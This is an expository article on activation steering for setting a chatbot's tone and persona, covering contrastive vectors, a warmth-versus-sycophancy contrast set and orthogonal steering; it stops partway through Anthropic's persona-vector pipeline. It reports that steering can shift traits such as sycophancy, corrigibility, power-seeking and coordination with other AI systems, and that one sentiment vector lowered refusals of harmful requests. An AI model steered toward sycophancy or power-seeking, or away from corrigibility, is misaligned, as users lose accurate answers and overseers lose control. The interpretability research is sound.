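# Controlling a chatbot's persona, tone and personality through its internal activations

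## How personas are set in deployed language models

A chatbot's persona is the character it presents to users through its tone, habits of response and role. The companies that run chatbots usually set the persona in advance by training the underlying language model or writing instructions for it. Since 2023, researchers have developed another method, called steering, which changes the numbers a model computes while it writes a reply.

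Suppose a customer tells an online shop's chatbot that an order due on Friday hasn't come. A neutral reply would be "Your order is running late. It will arrive on Tuesday." A warm reply with the same facts would be "I'm sorry, that's frustrating when you were counting on it. Your order is running late, but it will arrive on Tuesday." To make the chatbot give the warm reply, its operator can retrain the model, put an instruction before the conversation, or change the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text.

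### Training

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents, and at that stage it has no settled manner. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base receives half a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplies the name, then continues into unrelated scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

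That further training has several stages. Instruction fine-tuning gets the model to answer questions reliably. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and an optimiser then adjusts the first model's parameters towards replies that score well. Lambert describes this preference stage as largely a matter of style. One of Lambert's illustrations is a user who is panicking about a presentation: a blunt reply tells the user to practise and stop overthinking, and a warm one first acknowledges the stress and then suggests a single practice run. If the people comparing replies keep choosing the warm kind, warmth becomes the model's default for every user. Changing it again means more training, which is why operators who rent a model from someone else mostly use text. (The comparison with Big Five steering returns to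 fine-tuned character.)

### The system prompt

A system prompt is text that the operator places before the conversation. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) describes it as custom instructions for how the model should respond to user inputs. A persona prompt is such an instruction that tells the model what character or tone to adopt. A shop might write: "You are a friendly assistant for a furniture shop. Acknowledge the customer's feelings before you answer." This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and the shop can rewrite the prompt in a minute.

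More than one party can write instructions. OpenAI's May 2024 Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, separates platform messages, added by OpenAI, from developer messages, written by whoever builds the application, and user messages. OpenAI used to call developer messages "system" messages, and the shop's persona prompt would be one. OpenAI can also act as the developer. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it promises never to use system messages in products like ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. When instructions conflict, platform rules come first, then the developer's, then the user's, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*.

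The model learns this ranking during training. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition*, notes that the document serves as guidance for reinforcement learning from human feedback, so how reliably the model follows the ranking depends on how well that training worked. The system prompt, the customer's messages and the chatbot's own earlier replies form one long sequence, and the model computes each new word from all of it. Two sentences about friendliness may be followed by several thousand words of complaint. If the chatbot's last five replies were curt, they also affect the tone of the next one, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that the persona prompt takes priority.

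### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes how a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, generates text. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each an ID number; "cat" might be 1777. A lookup table converts each ID into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention mechanism adds information from other tokens and a small feed-forward network processes the result. By the end, the vector for "bad" in "not too bad, actually" differs from the vector for "bad" in "a bad fall", though both started from the same entry in the table. A final step converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks one, appends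 it to the text and repeats the process.

An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, it has 1,600 entries. A layer does not overwrite the activation it receives. It computes a change and adds it:

activation after the layer = activation before the layer + the layer's output

The running total is called the residual stream. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) takes the term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *Steering smarter* (Abdullah and Mahajani) compares the stream to a channel through which all the layers communicate. *Talking Heads* traced this communication in two language models, where some layers wrote features into small regions of the stream and later layers read them. Steering uses the same arrangement.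 If an operator adds a vector to the stream at layer 13, layer 14 receives it just as it receives layer 13's own output.

### The steering equation

The basic operation is one line:

h' = h + αv

Steering replaces the activation h, taken at a chosen layer for a given token, with h' = h + αv, which the model carries forward. The trait vector v is a list of numbers, the same length as h, that corresponds to a trait such as warmth. The steering strength α is a single number that sets how far to move. If activations had only two numbers, with h = (1.0, 2.0) and v = (0.5, −0.2), a strength of 2 would give h' = (2.0, 1.6). A strength of −2 would move h equally far in the opposite direction, to (0.0, 2.4), and a strength of zero would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so the operator can turn the effect up, down or off between replies.

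Panickssery and colleagues show how the sign of a vector's strength affects a model's replies. They built a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, and applied it at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the model replied at strength 2 that this was a great idea. At strength −2, it declined to recommend the diet and talked about sugar and fat.

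The equation doesn't specify where in the model αv is added. Most of the work below adds it to the residual stream, but *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) uses the same equation and adds αv to the output of a layer's attention mechanism. The choice of layers and token positions also varies.

### How steering developed

In the word embeddings of the early 2010s, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen". By 2022, researchers could find vectors that made a language model produce a particular sentence, but finding each one required a separate, slow optimisation.

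Turner and colleagues compute a steering vector without searching for one. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two contrasting prompts, for example "Love" and "Hate", records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one set from the other. GPT-2-XL normally continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult, but it wrote a declaration of love when this vector was added. With a "weddings" vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. Steering also reduced fluency. When LLaMA-3 had to continue negative film reviews positively, steering raised its success rate from 42% to 67% and its disfluency score from 6.1 to 15.2.

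Two months later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed a broader framework in *Representation Engineering*. They distinguished reading, or finding a direction that shows whether a concept such as honesty is active in the model, from control, or changing the activations. Their simplest form of control is R' = R ± v, the steering equation without the strength term. They noted that its main weakness is that it applies the same vector whatever the input. A vector for warmth, for example, would be applied equally to a customer reporting a bereavement and one asking about opening hours. Their alternative computes a new vector for each input by running the input under two contrasting prompts, which works better but takes more computation.

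Contrastive activation addition, from Panickssery and colleagues, kept the fixed vector and made it less noisy. (Later papers often cite this work as Rimsky et al., after its first author's earlier name.) In place of a single pair of prompts it uses a contrast set, a collection of paired texts that differ in the target trait and as little else as possible. Their pairs were multiple-choice questions, each ending once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer. The vector is the mean difference over all N pairs:

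v = (1/N) × Σ [activation with the trait − activation without it]

The vectors were also tested together with system prompts on Llama 2 13B Chat, using 50 questions for each behaviour. The score was the average probability the model gave to the answer that matched the behaviour. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction or change, the score was 0.57 with no prompt or vector, 0.79 with a prompt asking for it, 0.83 with the vector and 0.93 with both. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the sycophancy score under every prompt, and all nine combinations of prompt and vector setting scored between 0.55 and 0.67. The sycophancy vector, which produced the dessert reply, was one of the weaker ones on this test.

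*Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2024) applied the technique to tone. The method needs only text sorted by style, not pairs. The paper used three sources: restaurant reviews from Yelp, Reddit comments labelled by emotion, and Shakespeare alongside modern translations. A style vector is the average activation for one style minus the average for the others. Steering clearly shifted Alpaca-7B's answers towards the chosen emotion on 49 prompts that left room for opinion, but changed almost nothing on 50 factual questions, such as who painted the Mona Lisa. This would suit a shop that wants a friendlier chatbot without changing the facts it gives customers. When the steering was too strong, the text became incoherent, and in one case the model repeated the word "sadly" over and over.

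That study used classifiers for scoring. Its follow-up, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people. At a steering strength of about 0.15, readers reliably noticed a stronger target emotion and still found the text comprehensible. The effect was large for disgust and fear, but there was almost none for surprise.

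| Work | Source of the vector | Where it is added | Strengths used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | One pair of prompts | One layer, start of the prompt | Usually below 15 |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Mean difference over many pairs | One layer, every token after the user's prompt | −2 to 2 in the examples here |
| Konen and colleagues | One style's average minus the others' | Layers 18 to 20 | 0.8 to 1.6 in most published examples |
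| Diallo and colleagues | One style's average minus the others' | All layers | 0 to 0.35 |

The strengths in the last column cannot be compared directly, because a longer vector needs a smaller α and the effects of steering at every layer add up. A reported strength of 2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the vector's length and which layers were steered. Desai and colleagues remove the differences in length by rescaling v to length one.

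### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding one fixed vector can make replies warmer in a predictable way only if the model encodes warmth, at least roughly, as a direction in its activations. The general form of this assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong version, all or nearly all features correspond to directions, and in its weak version, some do. Braun considers the strong version almost certainly false for transformers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects clear counterexamples. For instance, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Friday to Saturday, and no single vector represents "one day later".

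The weak version has much better support, but it is hard to refute, since a defender can always reply that the failed feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. They also separate two questions that people often run together: whether a simple linear readout can recover a feature from the activations, and whether the model uses that feature when it produces its output. Steering bears on the second. Many papers, they point out, cite the hypothesis to justify steering without testing it in the setting at hand. The theory does not quite cover the practice either, because the mathematical results concern the final layer and steering tends to work best in the middle ones.

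Even where a direction for a trait exists, the vector researchers compute may include other features. Models store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a vector computed from a limited sample can also pick up whatever else occurs alongside the trait. Konen and colleagues saw this with their Yelp vector. When they asked about a typical family day in 1980 and steered towards positive sentiment, the reply was mostly about breakfast, lunch and dinner. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that three independent concepts cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions, so steering one shifts another. Braun cites a case from Zou and colleagues in which steering towards positive sentiment also made a model less likely to refuse harmful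 requests.

The hypothesis is therefore a working assumption that someone has to check for each trait. Braun did so on 36 datasets about assistant behaviour and personality, using Llama 2 7B Chat, and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. An operator can compute this similarity before steering the model.

### Tone, trait and persona

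The steering literature uses "persona", "tone" and "personality" loosely, though it helps to distinguish them. For example, Diallo and colleagues list persona as one attribute of style, next to politeness and formality.

Tone is the way a reply expresses its content. Abdullah and Mahajani show answers in several tones to a question about how gratitude changes a person's outlook. The expert version cites research, while the casual one opens with "omg" and makes much the same point.

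A trait is a tendency that shows up across many situations and can change what the reply recommends. Sycophancy is a trait, and the two dessert replies give opposite advice because of it.

A persona is a whole character, with several traits, a tone and usually a role. A furniture shop's chatbot, for example, might be patient with complaints, direct about prices, cheerful when greeting customers and unwilling to discuss competitors.

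Tone and trait are hard to separate in practice. Konen and colleagues asked their model how it would respond to a rude customer. It apologised and offered to sort out the problem quickly when steered towards joy, but when steered towards anger it still offered help and told the customer to treat it with respect. The steering vectors came from text sorted by emotion, yet they changed how the chatbot treated the customer.

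A persona is harder to produce with steering vectors than a single tone or trait because it requires combining several vectors. Abdullah and Mahajani report that adding two vectors often fails to produce both traits, and that instead the traits cancel out or the language becomes stilted. A prompt can describe a whole persona, such as a furniture-shop assistant, in one paragraph, so work on steering has mostly started with single traits.

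## Deriving a warmth vector from matched warm, neutral and cold replies

Operators who want a warm chatbot seldom want a sycophantic one, but the two traits tend to occur together. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a therapy chatbot whose patient feels low and wants to cheer up with some ice cream. The unsteered model approves but warns about overindulging. Steered towards sycophancy alone, it just agrees. Steered towards warmth and away from sycophancy, it sympathises, considers the drawbacks and suggests something healthier. To get replies like the last one, the team generated a contrast set for warmth, computed a vector from it and combined that vector with one for sycophancy.

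Their definition of warmth comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), a *Nature* article about fine-tuned models. Conversational warmth is the degree to which a reply leads the user to infer good intentions, through signs of trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. The idea comes from the stereotype content model in social psychology, where warmth is the judgement of whether someone intends to help or harm. A chatbot can signal warmth through empathy, patience or validation. The definition doesn't require agreement, so a warm reply can still correct the user or refuse a request.

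### Five versions of the same reply

The contrast set has 1,000 families, each with a user's message and five replies that run from −2 (very cold) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (very warm). All five replies must keep the same facts, recommendation, degree of certainty, degree of agreement with the user and any refusal. In an invented example where the user is wrong, a customer asks an online shop, "I've had this lamp for six weeks, but I can still return it, right?" The shop accepts returns for 30 days.

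| Level | Reply |
|---|---|
| −2, very cold | No. The return period is 30 days and it has ended. You had a month to read the policy. |
| −1, cold | No. The return period is 30 days and it has ended. |
| 0, neutral | No, the return period is 30 days, so it has ended for this lamp. |
| +1, warm | I'm afraid not, sorry. The return period is 30 days, so it has ended for this lamp. |
| +2, very warm | I'm so sorry, I know you were hoping to send it back. The return period is 30 days, so it has ended for this lamp. |

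The very warm reply sympathises but concedes nothing. If it offered to make an exception, a vector computed from such replies would contain leniency as well as warmth. The very cold reply must show sustained rejection, contempt or callous distance, so brevity alone is not enough. Neutral replies are clear and professional.

Language models wrote all 5,000 replies. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Claude Opus 5 wrote the first 300 families. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the other 700 in batches of 20, because much larger batches had produced more repetitive text in pilot runs. Every family contains all five levels, so differences between the models' writing styles cannot explain the difference between warm and cold replies.

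### Checking the contrast set

Ogasawara and colleagues had another model, GPT-6 Astra, review every family without seeing the warmth labels or the name of the generator. Each family came with a specification of what its replies had to convey. The reviewer found that 90.2% of replies met all six criteria in the specification and 94.7% preserved every required fact. In 6,100 checks on individual facts, it found the fact missing or incomplete 260 times and contradicted only 12 times.

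A family is properly matched only if all five replies pass, and 73.8% of families met that standard. In three initial rounds of 100 families, between 73.6% and 80.2% of replies met all the criteria, compared with 96.2% in the final 700 families. The team kept the weaker families because they added variety and the full set still produced a working vector.

For 503 families, the specification required the replies to contradict a false belief the user held. No reply at any level of warmth endorsed the belief. This is the most important check because the vector is supposed to change warmth without affecting sycophancy. If the warm replies had endorsed false beliefs more often than the cold ones, the mean difference would have included sycophancy as well as warmth.

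*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) found that corrupted examples change both the direction and the length of a steering vector. An operator can often correct for the length by tuning the steering strength, but correcting the direction requires better data.

### Length, topic and other shortcuts

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much steering worsens when the vector also picks up an unrelated difference between the examples, such as their topic. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They computed each concept's vector by subtracting the average over all concepts from that concept's average. With the skewed data,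 the vector pointed largely along the topic direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306.

Their remedy keeps only the part of the vector along directions in which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do. With the same skewed data, it scored 0.543 without topic labels. The warmth set controls for topic more simply, because all five replies in a family answer the same message.

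Matching replies by message does not remove differences in length. The very warm reply was longer than the very cold one in 79.5% of families, by 7.7 words on average, although the team had varied and constrained length to prevent this. Some difference is hard to avoid because curtness is one way of being cold.

To test how well such cues predict warmth, the team trained simple classifiers to sort replies into cold, neutral and warm. Always guessing the most common class gives 40% accuracy. Word count alone gave 48.3%, and seven surface features, including length, punctuation and counts of words like "we" and "you", gave 65.6%. A classifier that could use the full vocabulary reached 74.3%, so the surface features achieved about three quarters of its improvement over guessing. Some of these features are part of how people express warmth, and Ibrahim and colleagues count inclusive pronouns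 among its signs. Length is harder to justify as a sign of warmth. If the vector partly encodes length, a shop that makes its chatbot warmer will also make it wordier.

Established datasets have the same weakness. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, using a classifier given only six features of each answer, such as negation, hedging and length. The classifier separated correct from incorrect answers with 68.9% accuracy. The paper's cleaning procedure repeatedly removes the pair of answers that most strengthens this shortcut and refits the classifier. This left 476 of 790 pairs, on which the classifier barely beat chance. Ogasawara and colleagues recommend such an audit for any steering dataset. They report the results of their own audit but did not prune the warmth set.

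### From replies to a vector

The team computed the vector from only the very warm and very cold replies, to get the widest possible separation and because the intermediate levels were less distinct. A linear model trained to predict the level from the text correctly ordered 95.1% of cold–warm pairs but only 71.3% of pairs from neighbouring levels. It ordered all five replies correctly in 17.9% of families.

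Widely separated examples do not guarantee a better vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how strongly the trait appeared under steering. Because this comparison was between behaviours, more extreme examples might still help within a single trait. One could test this directly by computing a second warmth vector from the milder replies and comparing the two.

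Each multiple-choice question paired a very warm reply with its very cold counterpart, labeled A and B at random. As in earlier work with contrastive activation addition, the paired inputs differ only in the final letter, so both contain the words of both replies. Random labeling stops the vector from encoding a preference for A over B, but it does not solve the length problem, because the letter for the warm reply still marks the longer reply about four times in five.

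The arithmetic is easy to follow with invented activations of two numbers each. The neutral row is there for comparison.

| Level | Three activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Very warm | (4, 3), (5, 5), (6, 4) | (5, 4) |
| Neutral | (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 4) | (2, 3) |
| Very cold | (1, 1), (2, −1), (3, 0) | (2, 0) |

The warmth vector is the very warm average minus the very cold average:

v = (5, 4) − (2, 0) = (3, 4)

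Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Using neutral replies as the baseline would give a different vector, (5, 4) − (2, 3) = (3, 1). *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes these as comparing a trait with its opposite and comparing it with its absence. They are related by a simple sum:

(warm − cold) = (warm − neutral) + (neutral − cold)

(3, 4) = (3, 1) + (0, 3)

Suppose the first number tracked expressions of care and the second tracked the absence of contempt. The warm-minus-cold vector would then push harder against contempt than towards care. A shop's chatbot is rarely contemptuous, so much of that push might do nothing useful. A warm-minus-neutral vector would be closer to the shop's goal of turning a professional reply into a friendly one. But it would be shorter and probably noisier, because the milder levels separate poorly.

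### Adding the vector or setting the coordinate

The steering equation from the previous section adds the same amount to every activation, wherever it starts along the vector. Ogasawara and colleagues propose parameterised steering, which instead moves every activation to the same position along the vector.

To find that position, first divide v by its length to get a vector of length one, u = (3, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8). The position of an activation x along u is the dot product u · x: multiply the matching entries and add the results. The very warm average has position 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2, and the very cold average has position 1.2. Parameterised steering then computes

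x' = x + (target − u · x)u

A strength of +1 sets the target at the position of the very warm average, −1 at that of the very cold average, and 0 halfway between them. The table shows both methods applied to two activations at a strength of +1.

| Activation | Position before | Position after adding v | Position after setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2.6 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| (5, 5) | 7.0 | 12.0 | 6.2 |

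The second activation was already warmer than the average very warm example. Adding v takes it to almost twice that average, into a region the contrast set doesn't cover, while setting moves it back slightly, to (4.52, 4.36). Repeating the setting step doesn't change the result, but each further addition pushes the activation further.

Parameterised steering partly answers Zou and colleagues' objection to fixed vectors, because the size of the change now depends on the activation. The target is still the same for every input, so a bereaved customer and one asking about opening hours would get the same warmth setting.

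The operation is an *affine* edit, one of an older family that multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a vector. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) already lists several uses of these edits. The newer work adds a scale on which +1 and −1 have a stated meaning. On single traits, adding and setting steered about equally well.

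### Choosing the strength range

A strength of 1 can be too much for one vector and too little for another. Panickssery and colleagues dealt with this by scaling the vectors for all their behaviours to the same length. Ogasawara and colleagues object that the result for sycophancy then depends on which other behaviours, such as wealth-seeking, are in the collection. They instead find a usable range of strengths for each vector separately.

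They try many strengths on training questions and record a trait score f, the average gap between the scores the model gives to the two answer letters. They then look for an interval from A to B that contains zero and has the smallest value of

loss = (|lowest score − f(A)| + |highest score − f(B)|)/2 + γ × (1 − (f(B) − f(A))/(B − A))

The first part is small when the ends of the interval reach the lowest and highest scores. The second part rewards a steep rise between the two ends. γ balances the two parts, and the team chose a value of 0.1.

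Suppose a vector scores −2.0 at strengths of −1 and −0.6, rises to 1.5 at 0.5 and falls back to 0.8 at 1. The full interval from −1 to 1 ends past the peak and has a loss of 0.31. The interval from −1 to 0.5 ends at the peak but includes the flat stretch between −1 and −0.6, for a loss of −0.13. Starting at −0.6 instead removes the flat stretch and lowers the loss to −0.22, the lowest of the three. The method then relabels the ends, so that −0.6 becomes −1 and 0.5 becomes +1. The team found roughly these limits for a real power-seeking vector.

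The choice of range made a large difference when the team steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards truthfulness, lower toxicity and lower bias at the same time. Without steering, the model chose the truthful answer on 63.0% of TruthfulQA questions. This fell to 43.5% when the team added the three vectors at their original strengths, and to 54.0% when they added them within the chosen ranges. Parameterised steering raised it to 84.0%. The loss measures only the choice between two letters, so an operator would still have to check that the model writes fluently throughout the range.

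### Separating two overlapping vectors

Unless the warmth and sycophancy vectors are at right angles, steering along one also moves the activations along the other. Orthogonalisation replaces the ordinary coordinates with a new set in which each trait has its own coordinate.

Suppose activations have three numbers, the warmth vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a sycophancy vector is (1, 0, 0). Both vectors have length one, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. The activation x = (5, 4, 7) has position 6.2 along the warmth vector and 5 along the sycophancy vector. If an operator sets sycophancy to 1, the activation becomes (1, 4, 7) and its warmth position drops to 3.8. Setting warmth back to 6.2 then raises sycophancy to 2.44. If the operator instead sets warmth to 6.2 first and sycophancy to 1 second, sycophancy ends at 1 and warmth at 3.8, so the outcome depends on which trait the operator sets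 last.

The team's method has eight steps, of which the operator needs to do the first three only once:

1. Find perpendicular axes for the plane that contains both trait vectors. Here these are simply the first two coordinates.
2. Write the trait vectors in terms of those axes: (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0).
3. Prepare the inverse conversion, from positions in the plane to amounts of each vector.
4. Project the activation onto the plane, which gives (5, 4).
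5. Save the remainder, (0, 0, 7), which steering must not touch.
6. Convert (5, 4) into amounts of the two vectors. The answer is 5 of warmth and 2 of sycophancy, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (1, 0) = (5, 4).
7. Change these amounts as desired, for example by lowering sycophancy from 2 to −2 and leaving warmth at 5.
8. Convert back and restore the remainder. The result is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) − 2 × (1, 0) = (1, 4), or (1, 4, 7) with the third number.

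In practice the method also rescales each amount so that the two sides of the contrast set average +1 and −1. The order of the traits no longer matters, and the extra computation is small because it involves only one dimension per trait.

In this example, the activation still ended at (1, 4, 7), the same point it reached when the operator set sycophancy directly. Its position along the original warmth vector still fell from 6.2 to 3.8, but the new warmth number stayed at 5 because it measures only the part of warmth that sycophancy doesn't share. Whether the chatbot's replies stay warm depends on which of these two quantities the model uses, and that can't be determined from the geometry. Xenos and colleagues cite recent evidence that making vectors perpendicular does not guarantee independent behaviour.

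Ogasawara and colleagues tested the method most fully on traits such as power-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.87. They varied the strength of one trait and measured how much the other's score moved. Across the strongly correlated pairs, this disturbance averaged 1.51 with plain addition and 0.83 with orthogonal parameterised steering. They could also steer one trait over roughly twice the range, 3.22 instead of 1.55, while holding the other at −1. Parameterised steering without orthogonalisation also reached 3.22, so the wider range came from setting the coordinates.

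On the newer Qwen 3 8B, the full method had a wider average range than addition when the second trait was at −1 (0.69 against 0.54), but a narrower one when it was at +1 (0.38 against 0.62).

### Warmth and sycophancy scores

The results for warmth and sycophancy come from testing Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023, on multiple-choice questions. Each score is the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the letter of the warm or sycophantic answer.

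| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by adding the vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, by adding in orthogonal coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, with the orthogonal parameterised method | 51.5 | 43.0 |

The warmth vector on its own raised warmth by only 4.5 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged. Steering away from sycophancy with the other vector lowered warmth by 35 points. The full method recovered part of that loss and did 13 points better than plain addition, but warmth still ended 18.5 points below its unsteered level. The steered model was less sycophantic than the original but also colder, choosing the very cold reply on 57% of the questions, so it fell well short of the kind and candid therapist in the ice cream example.

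Switching to orthogonal coordinates does not by itself explain the 12-point gain. Adding 2 to the warmth amount in step 7 and converting back in step 8 moves the activation by twice the warmth vector, just as plain addition does. The two runs must therefore have moved the activations by different distances or applied the vectors differently.

Ogasawara and colleagues suggest that the data are partly responsible. When they plotted the training examples by warmth and sycophancy, almost none fell in the warm, non-sycophantic region. The replies never endorsed a false belief, but the model's activations did not separate warmth from sycophancy.

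Which letter a chatbot chooses is also an imperfect guide to what it writes. Unsteered Llama 2 7B Chat preferred the very cold reply on 38.5% of the questions, but it would be unlikely to write to users with contempt that often. The team used a judge model, GPT-5-mini, to score open-ended replies for power-seeking, coordination and similar traits. When the second trait was at −1, the average steering range on the judge's ten-point scale was 2.24 with the full method and 1.95 with addition. When it was at +1, the ranges were 3.29 and 2.79. For warmth, the open-ended evidence consists of examples such as the one about ice cream.

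Automated scores of open-ended text can be hard to interpret. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) steered Llama, Gemma and Qwen models towards different components of empathy. Random vectors of the same length changed the text about as much as the empathy vectors did, although only the vector for emotional response raised the emotional score more than random vectors did. The classifier that produced this score was trained on examples of emotional reactions, so it might give high scores to emotional vocabulary even when a reply shows no understanding of the user. Only human readers can tell whether a reply shows understanding or just uses emotional words. The same applies to conversational warmth, which is defined by what the user infers.

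### Fine-tuning for warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues made models warmer by fine-tuning them, so their results do not directly measure the effects of a steering vector. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to be warmer while keeping its meaning and facts. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. The models' scores on an automated warmth measure rose steeply over the first two passes through the data, and human raters also judged the fine-tuned models to be warmer.

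The team tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models gave wrong answers 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the probability of an error by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points for the increase in errors, well above the 7.43-point average.

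To measure sycophancy, the team added a false belief to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the message also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points.

Several controls support the view that warmth caused the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B dropped 8.6 points on knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter than the originals', the reverse of the pattern in the steering contrast set, but their error rate was still 6.99 points higher after adjusting for length. When the team fine-tuned three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the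 originals', depending on the model and condition. Asking for warmth in a system prompt also reduced accuracy, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a larger set of similar conversations, using either warm replies or, as a control, replies with their tone unaltered. The control did similar or greater damage. Llama 8B's score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either set of replies. Its score on a test of honesty fell from 0.50 to 0.42 with the warm replies and to 0.34 with the unaltered ones. They conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests.

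This objection is serious for small models, but it does not explain why the cold-trained 32B, 70B and GPT-4o models went through the same kind of training without a consistent loss. It also does not explain Shi and colleagues' own finding that a system prompt asking for warmth throughout, with no training, lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on general knowledge questions from 0.732 to 0.620. A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional messages avoided the loss. Their sycophancy test also could detect little harm from training, because Llama 8B resisted the user's view on only 3.7% of questions before any fine-tuning.

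Fine-tuning for warmth increased sycophancy, while adding the warmth vector to Llama 2 7B Chat changed it only from 85.0 to 84.5. However, the two studies measured sycophancy differently. Ibrahim and colleagues asked factual questions with known answers, whereas the steering study's questions concerned users' views on language research. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that this difference matters in some models. In Llama 3.1 8B, a vector built from opinion questions could move opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points but factual sycophancy by only 11. In Gemma 3 12B, vectors for the two kinds were nearly interchangeable.

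The link between warmth and compliance also varies between models. In an exploratory measurement, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the directions for warmth and for compliance with unsafe requests were strongly aligned in Llama 3.1 8B but only weakly aligned in Mistral and Qwen models. An operator would therefore need to measure a warmth vector's side effects again for each new model.

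## Anthropic's persona vectors, built from a written description of a trait

Ogasawara and colleagues had to create a dataset of matched replies before they could compute their warmth vector. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, presents a method that requires less work and starts from a trait's name and a short description. An automated pipeline generates contrasting replies and computes a vector from them. Anthropic calls the result a persona vector, although it corresponds to a single trait rather than a whole character.

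Chen and colleagues focused on three traits that developers want to avoid: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (the tendency to make up information). They also experimented with politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which anyone can download and modify.

### From a description to a vector

Suppose a furniture shop wants a vector for patience. The pipeline has six steps:

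1. The operator describes the trait, for example as "staying calm and being willing to explain things again".
2. A language model turns the description into five pairs of opposing instructions and 20 questions. One instruction might ask for an assistant that never minds repeating itself, and its opposite for one that is tired of explaining. A question might be "I still can't attach the legs. Can you go through it again?"
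3. The shop's own model answers every question under every instruction, which gives 100 combinations on each side.
4. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for patience and for coherence, and the pipeline discards the failures.
5. The pipeline averages the activations over all the tokens of each reply. At every layer, it then subtracts the average for the impatient replies from the average for the patient ones.
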